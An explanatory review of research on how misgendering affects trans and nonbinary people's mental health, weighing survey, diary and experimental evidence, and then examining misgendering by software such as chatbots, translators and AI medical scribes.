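Family support could explain a good deal more, and the Trevor Project did not adjust for it. Suppose 7 per cent of 1,000 trans teenagers in supportive homes attempt suicide, as do 20 per cent of 1,000 in hostile homes, and pronouns make no difference in either group. Others respect the pronouns of 800 teenagers in the supportive homes and 200 in the hostile ones. Among the 1,000 whose pronouns are respected, 56 from supportive homes and 40 from hostile ones would attempt suicide, a rate of 9.6 per cent. Among the other 1,000, the numbers would be 14 and 160, a rate of 17.4 per cent. This gap is bigger than the real one,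 even though pronouns caused none of it, and adjusting for age, sexual orientation, gender identity and race would not remove it.

Respect for pronouns may be one visible sign of a household that is kind in general, and some of the Trevor Project's own figures fit this explanation. In its 2025 survey, 18 per cent of trans and nonbinary young people had attempted suicide where none of the people they lived with respected their pronouns, 13 per cent where some did and 7 per cent where all did. The rate was similarly 13 per cent for those whose home did not support their gender and 8 per cent for those whose home did, and the same two rates applied to schools without and with a gender-neutral toilet. A school with such a toilet probably treats trans pupils better in many other ways. The Trevor Project's *Latest Research* page also reports that in its follow-up study of 1,689 LGBTQ+ young people,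 those with high family support had 45 per cent lower odds of suicidal thoughts over the past year.

The same survey also contains evidence for the other side. If suicide attempts depended only on whether young people described their home as supportive, no way of dividing the sample could produce a gap of more than five points, but the pronoun question produces a gap of 11. So either pronouns matter in their own right, or the pronoun question measures how a family treats a child better than asking directly does. The second is quite possible, because "supportive" is vague, while teenagers know which pronouns their family uses for them.

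Two smaller studies did take support or rejection into account. Stephen Russell and three colleagues reported in 2018 on whether 129 trans and gender-nonconforming people aged 15 to 21 in three American cities could use their chosen name at home, at school, at work and with friends. For each additional setting in which they could, suicidal thoughts were 29 per cent lower and suicidal behaviour 56 per cent lower, after adjustment for social support and personal characteristics. The sample is small for outcomes like these, so the percentages are imprecise. The study also covered names rather than pronouns, although people who accept one usually accept the other.

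Pease, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Minority stressors and their associations with severe psychological distress among gender-diverse people*, combined two surveys with 363 participants, whose average age was 22. They examined family rejection, the threat of harm, and identity invalidation, which includes misgendering. Each was associated with more distress when analyzed separately, but only invalidation remained associated with distress when the researchers analyzed them together.

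This is the best survey evidence that misgendering is more than a sign of a hostile family. It is not conclusive, because the results varied by gender and invalidation covers more than pronouns. Also, when one analysis includes several related experiences, the one measured most accurately tends to show the strongest link to mental health, whether or not it does the most harm.

### Pronouns among other slights

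People who are often misgendered are likely to experience other slights as well, such as intrusive questions about surgery. Wright and colleagues tried to separate misgendering from these other slights with the Gender Identity Microaggressions Scale, which scores misuse of pronouns separately. They first measured how that score alone was associated with five outcomes, then adjusted for the other four kinds of slight and for personal characteristics, including disability, stage of transition and how participants thought others perceived their gender. The figures below compare people one standard deviation apart on the pronoun score.

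| Outcome | Pronoun score alone | After adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, 0 to 27 | 1.18 points higher | 0.13 points higher (−0.45 to 0.71) |
| Anxiety, 0 to 21 | 1.05 points higher | 0.16 points higher (−0.39 to 0.72) |
| Ever had suicidal thoughts | odds 1.90 times as high | 1.49 times (1.09 to 2.03) |
| Ever attempted suicide | odds 1.37 times as high | 1.13 times (0.90 to 1.42) |
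| Ever harmed themselves without suicidal intent | odds 1.79 times as high | 1.46 times (1.18 to 1.84) |

The links with depression and anxiety all but disappear, and the link with suicide attempts is no longer clear. Those with suicidal thoughts and self-harm remain. (One sentence of the article gives 1.83 as the adjusted figure for self-harm, but that number belongs to the whole scale.)

The remaining odds ratio of 1.49 for suicidal thoughts makes the difference seem larger than it is, because 91.5 per cent of the participants had had such thoughts at some point. Odds 1.49 times as high would raise that proportion to about 94 per cent. The same odds ratio would matter far more for a rare outcome.

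Wright and colleagues rightly call this part of their work exploratory. They ran 25 adjusted comparisons between types of slight and outcomes, and five were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. So at least one of the five results is probably real, but these data can't show which would hold up in a new sample.

The adjustment may also be too severe. One of the other scores measures denial of gender identity, and someone who refuses to accept that a trans woman is a woman will usually call her *he*. Holding denial constant therefore removes much of the hostile misgendering and leaves mainly the careless kind. The near-zero result for depression could mean that a wrong pronoun does little lasting harm when it does not express rejection, or equally that the analysis cannot separate the effects of misgendering and denial because the two tend to occur together.

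*Gender minority stress, resilience, and mental health* (Burgwal, van der Miesen and colleagues, 2026) reports an Amsterdam team's survey of 172 adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had been referred to a gender clinic. The team drew a network of 12 points, nine for the minority stress and resilience scales and three for depression, other emotional problems and suicidality. A line joins two points if their scores are correlated after adjusting for the other ten. Non-affirmation had the strongest connections overall. Its closest link was to negative expectations about the future, as minority stress theory would predict.

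Burgwal and colleagues suggest that "deactivating" non-affirmation might keep other stressors from affecting mental health. Their data alone can't support this, as they partly acknowledge, because the lines in the network have no direction and so don't show which factor influences which. Much of the strength of non-affirmation also comes from its links with other stress scales that the same teenagers filled in, so its central position doesn't show that it is the main cause of depression. The ranking is also fairly fragile. The team's test found that it would stay much the same if they dropped up to 28.5 per cent of the participants, but the recommended minimum is 25 per cent and a comfortable figure is 50.

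Burgwal and colleagues also doubt some of the questionnaire's items on non-affirmation, which seem to record what teenagers do to avoid being seen wrongly, such as managing how they look, rather than how others treat them. Unexpectedly, adolescents who felt closer to other trans people reported slightly more non-affirmation. The researchers think that contact with a supportive community may make young people more alert to a lack of support elsewhere.

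### Who answers these surveys

Trans people are hard to study by random sampling because they are a small part of the population. The Washington Times (2024) reported on a Canadian national mental health survey in which 52 of 9,861 respondents identified as something other than their sex. At that rate, a random survey would need over 200,000 people to include as many nonbinary participants as Trans PULSE Canada did. Researchers therefore recruit through social media, Pride festivals, charities and friends of friends.

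The Trevor Project recruited for its 2025 survey through advertisements, influencers, LGBTQ+ organisations and its own contacts. People recruited this way may be more involved in trans communities than others and have stronger views about pronouns, but it is less clear that they are in worse health. The charity compared its trans participants aged 13 to 18 with trans pupils in a nationally representative survey of American high schools from 2023. In the charity's sample, 16 per cent had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 26 per cent in the school survey. The surveys took place in different years, and the school survey included only 612 trans pupils, but the comparison does not suggest that the charity's methods inflate the rate.

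Wright and colleagues accept that their recruitment may have exaggerated how common mental illness is, but argue that the links between slights and illness should remain valid. This is often right, because a sample with too many depressed people can still show correctly whether those who are misgendered are more depressed.

A survey can find a link between misgendering and depression that doesn't exist in the population if people with both experiences are especially keen to take part. Suppose 1,000 trans people fall into four equal groups, according to whether others often misgender them and whether they are depressed, so the two are unrelated. One in five of those who are both depressed and often misgendered answer the survey, because the subject matters to them, compared with one in ten of everyone else. The survey gets 50 answers from that group and 25 from each of the others. Among respondents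 who are often misgendered, 50 out of 75 (67 per cent) are depressed, compared with 25 out of 50 (50 per cent) of the rest. The odds ratio among respondents is 2, although it is 1 in the population.

How far this happens is unknown, but some surveys are more exposed to it than others. Wright and colleagues called theirs the "TRANS: Microaggressions & Mental Health" survey, so potential participants could see what the researchers were interested in. Trans PULSE Canada covered health and well-being in general, and misgendering was one topic in an hour-long questionnaire. Its recruiters also stressed that people did not have to call themselves trans. It is less exposed to this bias and also had the weakest links, though its heavier adjustment could account for that.

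### Which comes first

Even with a perfectly random sample, a survey that questions people only once cannot show whether misgendering came before depression. Depressed people may remember more wrong pronouns than others do, and none of these studies checked the reports independently. The anxious temperament that critics of minority stress theory emphasise would have the same effect, and Wright and colleagues, Jacobsen and colleagues, and the Trevor Project did not adjust for it.

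For some outcomes, the questions also don't establish which came first. Wright and colleagues asked whether participants had ever harmed themselves and whether others had ever misused their pronouns. Someone who harmed themselves at 14 and first told anyone they were trans at 25 is recorded as having experienced both. The researchers say they cannot rule out that poor mental health came before the slights.

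Fear could also produce both the misgendering and the anxiety. In the Canadian data, 84 per cent of nonbinary people who always had to change their name or pronouns depending on who they were with reported daily misgendering, against 24 per cent of those who never had to. People hide in this way because their surroundings feel unsafe. Hiding leads to more misgendering, and the lack of safety may itself make them anxious.

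The bias can also understate the harm. For example, a child's suicide attempt may frighten parents into using pronouns they had refused to use. The child would then be counted among those whose pronouns are respected, with an attempt in the past year, so the gap between the groups would look smaller than the effect of the earlier refusal. To find out what usually happens, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly and see whether they feel worse after being misgendered.

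## Diaries, follow-up studies and experiments

In a diary study, people answer the same short questions daily for days or weeks, usually on their phones. Researchers can then compare a person's worse days with their better ones. A single survey only lets researchers compare different people, who differ in many ways besides how often others misgender them.

### Two people over five days

Suppose two trans women, Jo and Lena, record every evening how many times someone used the wrong pronoun for them and rate their distress from 0 to 10.

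| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo: wrong pronouns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Jo: distress | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Lena: wrong pronouns | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Lena: distress | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

On average, Lena hears two more wrong pronouns a day than Jo, and her distress is 4 points higher. This between-person effect is 2 points of distress for each extra wrong pronoun. A single survey can detect only this kind of difference. But Lena may have lost her job or been anxious since childhood, and either could account for some of the 4 points.

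The within-person effect comes from comparing each woman with herself. For both Jo and Lena, distress is 1 point higher on days when they hear one more wrong pronoun. Lena's lost job can't explain this, because she was unemployed on both Monday and Wednesday. The rest of the between-person effect must have another source. It could be the lost job or years of misgendering, whose accumulated effect five days of diaries would not pick up.

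If Jo had written 2 every evening and Lena 6, whether or not anyone had misgendered them that day, the difference between their scores would hardly change, but the within-person effect would be zero.

Real data can mix up the two effects. For a doctoral dissertation, Truszczynski (2019) questioned 109 trans and nonbinary people twice a day for 30 days. Those who had scored higher on resilience at the start were less likely to report discrimination. Resilient people may dismiss remarks that others would report, or people who face little discrimination may find it easier to stay resilient.

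Comparing a person with herself still leaves other explanations possible. If Lena sees her father on Wednesdays, and he calls her *he* and also quarrels with her about money, the quarrel may be what upsets her. A low mood may also come first and make her notice more slips. To check the order, researchers test whether misgendering on one day predicts mood on the next, after adjusting for mood on the first day. That test misses effects that fade by the next day. Jo's distress rises to 3 on Tuesday and is back at 2 on Wednesday, so the test would show no effect even if the pronoun had hurt her.

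### Ten days in south-west England

Doyle, Georgiev and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and mental health consequences of microaggressions*, followed 39 trans and nonbinary people for ten days in early 2022. Most were white, about three quarters were nonbinary, just over half were university students, and their average age was 25. An app prompted them at seven each evening to report on the past 24 hours. They completed 351 of 390 possible entries, and being paid up to £40 may have helped.

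Each entry included a checklist of 13 slights from the Gender Identity Microaggressions Scale. Participants reported 246 incidents, of which 167 were misuse of pronouns. Pronoun misuse occurred on 34 per cent of days and affected 72 per cent of participants at least once. Participants reported behavioural discomfort, such as someone avoiding the seat next to a trans person, four times.

The figure of 167 is a count of ticked boxes. Only two of the 13 items concerned pronouns, so a participant could add at most two incidents a day to the total, however often strangers used the wrong pronoun. The true number of wrong pronouns was probably much higher.

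On days when participants ticked one more pronoun item than usual, they rated their gender dysphoria 0.328 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.088 to 0.570). Gender dysphoria is distress at a mismatch between a person's gender and their body or how others see them. The estimate holds the other four kinds of slight constant, so other slights on the same day do not easily explain it.

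Misuse of pronouns had no clear same-day link with the other three outcomes. The estimate for depressive symptoms was 0.061 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with an interval from −0.112 to 0.234. It was slightly below zero for anxious symptoms and −0.108 on a 7-point scale for self-esteem, where the interval also included zero. The anxiety questions may have been too severe to pick up the effect of a wrong pronoun, since one of the two asked about "spells of terror or panic".

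The association with dysphoria is small for any one day. Participants ticked an average of 0.48 pronoun items a day, so if the association were entirely causal, misgendering would have raised the group's average dysphoria by about 0.16 points. For someone who ticked both items every day, the increase would be about 0.66 points, or roughly a tenth of the scale.

Chance is also a possible explanation. Doyle and colleagues compared five kinds of slight with four outcomes, and about one of these 20 within-person comparisons would be expected to look significant by chance. Two did. One linked pronouns with dysphoria, and the other linked denial of a person's gender with lower self-esteem but rests on only 16 incidents. The interval for pronouns and dysphoria implies a p-value of about 0.008, which is fairly strong for a single test but does not meet the 0.0025 threshold that the strictest correction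 for 20 tests would require. The team call these analyses exploratory.

The way they measured dysphoria also matters, because participants reported the wrong pronouns and rated their dysphoria on a single item in the same evening survey. Someone who has just recalled being called *he* may rate the day's dysphoria as high because of it. The dysphoria may also have come before the wrong pronoun. To support the view that the pronoun comes first, Doyle and colleagues cite interviews in which trans people describe wrong pronouns immediately setting off dysphoria.

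Stable differences between people are a poor explanation for the link. The analysis removes them, and people who were misgendered more than others over the ten days did not clearly feel worse on any of the four outcomes after the team adjusted for other slights. If a lasting trait such as anxiety were behind the link, it should have shown up most strongly in that comparison. But with 39 people, the between-person estimates are very imprecise, and the interval for dysphoria runs from −0.631 to 1.132.

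The 13 slights added together showed the opposite pattern. People who reported more of them had more dysphoria, depression and anxiety and lower self-esteem than others, but none of the same-day within-person effects was statistically significant. The clearest results for slights in general are therefore differences between people, which a confounder could produce. The article's conclusion that these experiences "have a negative impact" on mental health is stronger than its results support.

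Doyle and colleagues did not record who had used the wrong pronoun. They cite earlier research in which slights from friends and partners did more harm than slights from strangers. If that holds for pronouns, the average effect across all speakers is a poor guide to the effect of being misgendered by software.

### How long the effect lasts

Totals across the 13 kinds of microaggression did not predict how participants felt the next day. The team tested next-day effects only for these totals because most kinds occurred too rarely to test separately. The diaries therefore don't establish whether a wrong pronoun by itself affected how participants felt the next day.

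A longer American diary study gave a different result. *Daily experiences of minority stress and mental health* (Puckett, Dyar and colleagues, 2023) followed 167 trans and gender-diverse people, also with an average age of 25, for 56 days. Participants reported marginalisation on 25.1 per cent of days, and the study measured non-affirmation separately. On days when they experienced more marginalisation or non-affirmation, people had more negative and anxious feelings than usual for them. Both also predicted more negative feelings the next day and more symptoms of anxiety and depression the following week.

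Non-affirmation is closer to misgendering than marginalisation is. *Systems of cissexism and the daily production of stress* (2021) analyses what participants wrote in their own words in the same diaries. Many described non-affirmation such as misgendering. Others described being on alert for how people perceived their gender, or distress at news about other trans people.

Puckett and colleagues also tested what might explain the effect. Shame at being trans, brooding and isolation all helped explain it on the same day. In the prospective analyses, only non-affirmation was related to isolation and to later mood or symptoms. One plausible explanation is that people who have been misgendered avoid company and then feel worse for being alone.

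The two diary studies conflict less than they seem to. The British one was small, and Doyle and colleagues calculated that it could reliably detect only within-person effects of 0.20 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a weaker effect. Its next-day estimate for depressive symptoms (0.060) was about as large as the same-day one (0.055), with wide uncertainty around both. For dysphoria, the next-day interval ran from −0.129 to 0.190, which includes both zero and the same-day estimate for all slights (0.125). The American study could collect up to 9,352 daily entries, more than 25 times as many as the British one had.

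The researchers also asked about different things. A general question about negative feelings picks up small changes in mood that a question about worthlessness or panic would miss. Marginalisation can include open rejection or harassment, which may affect a person for longer than accidental misgendering by a stranger. This may partly explain why Doyle and colleagues had not expected next-day effects. They suggest that single slights have brief effects that build up over months and years. That may be right, but ten days of diaries can't show it, and an effect that is gone by the next evening could build up only through some further mechanism, such as learning to expect the next slight.

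Setting is another possible reason for the difference. For *The Role of Environmental Contexts on Impacts of Gender Minority Stress*, researchers surveyed 25 trans and gender-diverse adults twice a day for 21 days and asked where they were and whom they were with. Minority stress was associated with worse mood when participants were at home alone, but not when they were out alone. Perhaps people brood more at home because they have fewer distractions. With only 25 participants, the finding needs repeating, but it suggests that diary studies could disagree simply because their participants spent their days differently.

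The positive result also calls for caution. Phillips, Nikolaidis-Konstas and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative development of the daily identity-related stress and resilience model*, collected nightly diaries for 28 days from 50 LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24 in the American Southeast. All were at raised risk of suicide, and 58 per cent were trans or gender-diverse. Experiences related to their identity tended to continue from one day to the next. If a person who is misgendered on Monday is likely to be misgendered again on Tuesday, Monday's misgendering can predict Tuesday's mood even if its effect did not last overnight. To rule this out, an analysis must also include Tuesday's misgendering.

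Every night, Phillips and colleagues asked these young people for the best and worst event of the day. Participants mentioned their identity in 241 positive entries and 108 negative ones, and both kinds could occur on the same day. A checklist of slights would record a colleague saying *he* but not a friend correcting the colleague. Because participants were asked for one good and one bad event each night, the counts show only that identity came up more often in the best events than in the worst, not that positive events were more frequent overall.

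According to Doyle and colleagues, a 30-day diary study of 38 trans people by Botelho and colleagues (2023) linked discrimination and rejection to greater capability for suicide (roughly, a reduced fear of pain and death) on the same day but not on the next. Botelho's team did not separate differences between people from changes within them, so even the same-day link may only show that people who faced more discrimination and rejection tended to have greater capability.

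Researchers can also wait much longer between surveys. Lloyd and colleagues surveyed trans people in England twice, a year apart, and adjusted for participants' condition at the first survey. This guards against a result produced by people who were already depressed, stayed depressed and also reported more non-affirmation. The p-values for six small links through unmet psychological needs are all between 0.021 and 0.049, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 454 participants, strong effects would normally produce some much lower values. Two surveys are also too few to show that non-affirmation comes first, then the unmet need, then depression.

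### Experiments on being wrongly classified

An experiment that assigned pronouns at random would provide stronger evidence than any diary, but the nearest experiments put people at risk of being misclassified in another respect. *Role Rigidity* (Bosson, Prewitt-Freilino and Taylor, 2005) reports four studies of why people dislike breaking gender roles. Heterosexual men who do something stereotypically feminine may be taken for gay, and expecting this mistake was a source of their discomfort. A disclaimer that told the audience the men's actual identity eased the discomfort, and people who did not fear being misclassified even benefited psychologically from a challenging break with their role.

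Bosson, Taylor and Prewitt-Freilino (2006), in *Gender Role Violations and Identity Misclassification*, found that this expectation strongly predicted discomfort regardless of people's attitudes and views of themselves. Prewitt-Freilino and Bosson (2008), in *Defending the Self Against Identity Misclassification*, compared heterosexual men who broke a gender norm in public with and without a chance to signal their orientation. Those without the chance felt more discomfort and evaluated themselves less favourably on an indirect measure. Only telling the audience their orientation, directly or indirectly, protected the men, while a standard self-affirmation exercise, in which people typically reflect on something they value about themselves, did not.

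These experiments show that the prospect of being wrongly classified can upset people who have no history of minority stress over their gender. They also suggest that a chance to correct the mistake matters more than a general boost to self-esteem. People misgendered in person can usually correct the mistake on the spot, though doing so can be socially uncomfortable. If the error is in a document that has already been sent, they have to correct it with each reader separately.

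But the men feared being taken for gay, which is a stigmatised identity and a matter of orientation rather than gender. Bosson and colleagues describe them as at risk of becoming "falsely accused deviants", a phrase from the sociologist Howard Becker. Their discomfort could come entirely from the stigma rather than from being seen inaccurately. To separate the two, an experiment would have to misclassify people as members of a group that nobody looks down on. Participants in these studies also faced misclassification mostly as a risk they anticipated, whereas a trans woman whom a visitor calls *he* has experienced it.

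None of these experiments misgendered trans people. Experiments on misgendering have tended to study the people who do it, by describing a trans person to participants and counting the pronouns they use. These studies can show when speakers make the mistake, but not how it feels to be misgendered.

There are good reasons for the gap. An ethics committee would have to approve a plan to insult people on purpose, in a group with high rates of suicidal thoughts. Participants who were warned about the wrong pronoun may brace for it, or report the distress they think the researchers expect. If researchers gave no warning, they would be deceiving participants about the thing likely to hurt them. Even a successful experiment would measure only the effect of one wrong pronoun from a stranger in a laboratory, while minority stress theory is about the effects of misgendering over years.

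A safer design would randomly assign the remedy. A clinic could remind a random half of its receptionists to check patients' pronouns and then ask all the patients how they felt, without making anybody's visit worse. Software companies could easily do the same. A company that fixed its meeting summaries to use saved pronouns could release the fix to users in random order and, for a few weeks, compare those who had it with those who did not. Such a trial would isolate the effect of a program's errors, which no diary study has done.

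### Reviews of social transition in young people

Social transition means living as one's stated gender without medical treatment, usually with a new name, new pronouns and different clothes or hair. Other people then start using the new pronouns, so research on the effects of social transition seems directly relevant to misgendering. Two government bodies have commissioned assessments of this research.

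NHS England commissioned the Cass Review of its gender services for children, led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass. A University of York team reviewed the studies of social transition for it and published the results in 2024. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in January 2025 that condemned medical transition for minors and told the health department (HHS) to review the evidence. HHS published its report, *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025), in May and revised it in November, adding a supplement with peer reviews and its replies. One appendix brings together 17 earlier reviews, two of which covered social transition: the York review and one by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.

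HHS rates the certainty of the evidence on social transition as very low for every outcome it considered. This is the lowest of four levels in GRADE, a standard method for rating medical evidence, and it means reviewers have very little confidence in an estimate and think the true effect is probably substantially different. The main reason for the rating was that no study had followed children who transitioned socially alongside a suitable comparison group that did not. Most studies questioned people only once. The York team similarly described the evidence as limited and low in quality.

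The individual findings show why the York team was cautious. In one study the team reviewed, 92.7 per cent of children who had socially transitioned between the ages of three and 12 still had gender dysphoria or incongruence (a gender that doesn't match their recorded sex) an average of 5.4 years later. In another, it lasted into adolescence more often among children who had socially transitioned than among those who had not. People who worry about early social transition can take this as a sign that a new name and pronouns fix in place feelings that might have passed. But children with the strongest and most settled feelings are also the most likely to ask for a new name, in which case those feelings would explain both the transition and the persistence.

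Findings on social transition and mental health vary. RAND's reviewers found that social transition was associated with less suicidality, and in some studies the difference was greater for young people in unsupportive surroundings. Results were mixed for depression and inconsistent for anxiety and substance use. The reviewers found no evidence that social transition harmed mental health, and reported that only 3.5 per cent of children returned to a cisgender identity. The York team found that, among children with gender dysphoria, those who had socially transitioned did about as well psychologically as those who had not.

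For suicidality among adolescents, the York team had two studies with 9,840 participants in total, but 9,711 of them came from one survey, and 8,350 of those had socially transitioned as adults. In that survey, people who had transitioned in adolescence had higher odds of recent suicidal thoughts, and of ever having attempted suicide, than those who had transitioned as adults. However, the suicide attempts may well have come before the transition, and teenagers who come out at school may face bullying that adults avoid. The York review's favourable finding, about chosen names, is based on the remaining 129 participants. Stephen Russell's study had the same number of participants, so the finding is probably his and not new evidence.

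HHS found faults in both reviews, though it judged their overall risk of bias to be low. The York team searched for studies in April 2022, two years before publication, and did not make formal GRADE ratings. RAND's reviewers searched only one database and counted case reports and interview studies as evidence of treatment effects.

Researchers can't ethically assign children at random to have their chosen names ignored, so it is fair to object that GRADE favours randomised trials. But this doesn't excuse the lack of studies that follow similar children over time, some of whom transition socially and some of whom do not. A better objection is to treating a very low rating as evidence that social transition has no effect. HHS concludes that no reliable conclusions are possible about its benefits or its risks, so the rating gives no more support to the claim that using a child's new pronouns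 is harmful than to the claim that refusing to use them is.

The reviews also address a different question from the diaries. They concern whether a ten-year-old is better off in the long run for adopting a new name and pronouns, and the studies cannot separate the effect of the pronouns from that of the name, the clothes or the parents' support. Someone can be unsure about the long-term benefit to children and still think that a person who already lives as a woman is hurt when others call her *he*. Most of the uncertainty about children therefore has little bearing on software that uses the wrong pronoun for an adult who has stated the right one.

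## What trans and nonbinary people report about being misgendered by software

Most research on misgendering concerns what people call each other, so the findings apply to software only if its errors affect people in a similar way. The effects could differ for four reasons. A program has no intentions, so it does not express contempt when it writes *he* for a trans woman. It usually has no relationship with her. It can repeat the same error with thousands of people, and the error often appears in a document that others will read.

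One might expect misgendering by software to do less harm than misgendering by a person, because software has no intent and no relationship with the person it misgenders, but more harm because the error can be repeated and seen by more readers. Trans and nonbinary people have given researchers reasons for both expectations in interviews and small surveys, which can show why people mind but not how many do, or how much.

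### Whether intent matters

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people, three of whom worked in technology, for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018). The telephone interviews averaged 85 minutes and covered automatic gender recognition, which is software that classifies people as men or women by their face, body or voice. The researchers described possible uses in marketing, security and robotics and asked participants how they would feel if the software got their gender wrong. Seven thought it would be worse than being misgendered by a person, three thought it would be the same and three thought it would be better.

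Participants who thought being misgendered by software would be worse than being misgendered by a person often mentioned that computers seem objective. One trans man said that a person's perception is uncertain, whereas a computer's mistake would look like the result of a precise analysis of him. A nonbinary participant reasoned that the many people who built the software had all, in a sense, made the mistake. Others thought they could correct a person but not a machine, or did not want another source of misgendering in their lives.

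The three who thought it would be better saw the same software as crude. One said she would conclude that the machine was stupid and that its designers had made poor assumptions about gender. Another said that a person's mistake can mean a great deal, depending on who makes it, whereas there is less perception and intention behind a machine's. Among those who expected no difference, one pointed out that a person is ultimately responsible for the design either way. (Whether anyone is to blame for an error that nobody intended is a separate, ethical question.)

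How much the error hurts therefore seems to depend on how people interpret it. Someone who regards the software as an expert may take the error as a judgment of their appearance, while someone who regards it as crude may see only a flaw in the software. In minority stress theory, too, the distress an event causes depends on how people appraise it.

The difference in intent between software and people is also smaller than it appears, because people often misgender others without meaning to. The article by Hamidi and colleagues, for example, refers to one participant as *he*, almost certainly without contempt, although its table lists her pronouns as *she* and *they*.

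These answers are mostly predictions about imagined situations, and people often overestimate how long something will upset them. Opinions of computers may also have changed since 2018, in either direction. And gender recognition software analyses a person's body, whereas a meeting summariser that writes *he* for Alex may have had only a name and a job to go on. The objection about a seemingly precise analysis applies better to software that works from sound. Two participants said that people usually gendered them correctly in person but sometimes got it wrong on the phone or in voice chat, where they couldn't be seen. A program that works only from a voice has the same disadvantage.

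### Software that people confide in

Slights from strangers seem to do less harm than slights from friends, so a meeting summariser's errors might hurt less than those of a chatbot that someone talks to every night. *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots* (2024) reports interviews with 31 people, 18 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for emotional support. These conversations mattered a lot emotionally to the LGBTQ+ participants, who valued being able to speak without being judged or outed. Some described the chatbot as a companion. The straight participants more often had other people to turn to in a crisis.

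If a chatbot is the one place where nobody questions someone's gender, being misgendered by it could plausibly hurt more than being misgendered by a receptionist. The interviews did not test this, because they covered what people gained from chatbots, not how they reacted to being misgendered.

In English, a chatbot also has few chances to use the wrong pronoun for a user, because it addresses them as *you*. It can still get their gender wrong with other words, for example by advising a trans woman "as a man". The risk rises when she asks it to write about her, as in a reference or a letter to her landlord. It is higher still in languages such as Italian, where adjectives describing the person addressed usually have masculine or feminine endings.

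Software can anger people even though it has no opinion of them. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) describes trans and nonbinary participants who were frustrated, and at times outraged, by what ChatGPT wrote about nonbinary people. They found the text condescending and stereotyped, and some objected that it reduced a nonbinary person to their struggles. But they were judging how ChatGPT portrayed a group, and their complaints were not mainly about pronouns. Being misgendered is more personal, though it may also be easier to dismiss as a glitch.

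### One error, many people

Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021), in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed 19 nonbinary people about language software. Respondents tried programs that pick out the names of people and organisations in a text, programs that work out which words refer to the same person, and Google Translate. For each of the three, at least 16 respondents could think of undesirable outcomes for nonbinary people, and misgendering came up for all three.

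Survey respondents rated translation as the most harmful program. They scored the severity of each program's representational harm, meaning harm done by how a system portrays or fails to recognise a group. On the scale from 1 to 5, 3 meant that the harm noticeably affected people's lives for the worse, and 5 meant that it significantly hindered people's lives. Of the 17 people who answered, eleven gave a 4 or a 5 to translation, nine to the program that links words to people, and four to the one that finds names.

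Some respondents described possible practical consequences of being misgendered. A landlord's software might write *he* or *she* in a lease, forcing a tenant who uses *they* to sign an incorrect document or lose the home. In a medical conversation, translation software might use masculine words for a nonbinary patient who could be pregnant, and nobody would then ask about pregnancy before prescribing a drug. Respondents also thought that software that combines information about a person from different sources could reveal that they are trans or bring back their old name.

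Most of these are scenarios rather than incidents. The survey asked whether respondents could see or think of cases where something might go wrong, which almost anyone familiar with software could do, so the answers show how harm might happen, not how often it does. All the respondents knew something about AI, many were researchers or software engineers, and all but two were white. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this severely limits their conclusions, and say their main aim was to try out the survey itself. There is little evidence about people's actual encounters beyond the survey in *MisgenderMender* (2024), in which about a quarter of 33 respondents had come across misgendering in AI-generated text.

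In a larger project on language models, *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) surveyed 120 trans and nonbinary Americans and then held five workshops with 20 experts from the same community. They used the results to classify harms. Over half of the harmful behaviours they list are representational, such as stereotyping or leaving nonbinary people out. They class deadnaming as a risk to mental well-being, and failing to keep up with a person's new name or pronouns as a form of misinformation.

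They also distinguish harms that are visible in a single answer from those that appear only across many, which is useful for pronouns. If Alex has asked for *they*, one summary that uses *he* is already an error. But when a Finnish text does not reveal whether *hän* is a man or a woman, a single translation as *he* may be a reasonable guess. If a system does this nearly every time, women will usually get the wrong pronoun and nonbinary people always will, and no individual user could discover this from their own translation.

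Misgendering more people increases the total harm but does not make the error more painful for any one of them. An individual notices that the error keeps coming back. A colleague who uses the wrong pronoun may learn after two or three corrections, but the Zoom customer who had saved *she* as her pronoun kept getting *he* in her summaries. One person Hamidi and colleagues interviewed expected software to add to a steady stream of small comments and compared the effect to "death by a thousand paper cuts". If that is right, a mild error could matter a good deal to someone who already hears the wrong pronoun every day, though they might also barely notice one more.

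The participants had more pressing concerns than wrong pronouns, however. Ungless and colleagues asked the experts to choose three behaviours that developers should address first. The behaviours with the most votes were failing to challenge users' abusive language, showing only white or Western trans people, spreading misinformation (especially unsafe medical advice) and treating trans people's rights as a debate. This ranking is rough, because one expert called deadnaming itself misinformation and because the project set out to look beyond misgendering, which earlier research had concentrated on.

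### When the error enters a medical record

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to edit and sign. Suppose Daniel, the trans man who went by Sarah until 2019, sees a new doctor about abdominal pain. He says *I* and the doctor says *you*, so nobody uses *he* or *she* for him during the consultation. But the note is in the third person and needs one of those pronouns.

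*Clinical Note Generation From Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* reports that when a short conversation left the patient's gender unclear, several models mostly described the patient as a man. That default would misgender Maria and would be right for Daniel only by luck. But if Daniel mentioned a cervical screening test, that would be a strong cue for the model to use *she*.

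Doctors have noticed wrong pronouns in the notes that AI scribes draft. Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, interviewed 22 doctors who had tried a scribe at Stanford. One recorded a one-line introduction before going into the room so that the software would get the pronouns right, because changing them afterwards was harder. Another complained that the notes never used the patient's name, only pronouns. In a note like that, a wrong pronoun could appear in almost every sentence. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California, who also reported correcting wrong pronouns.

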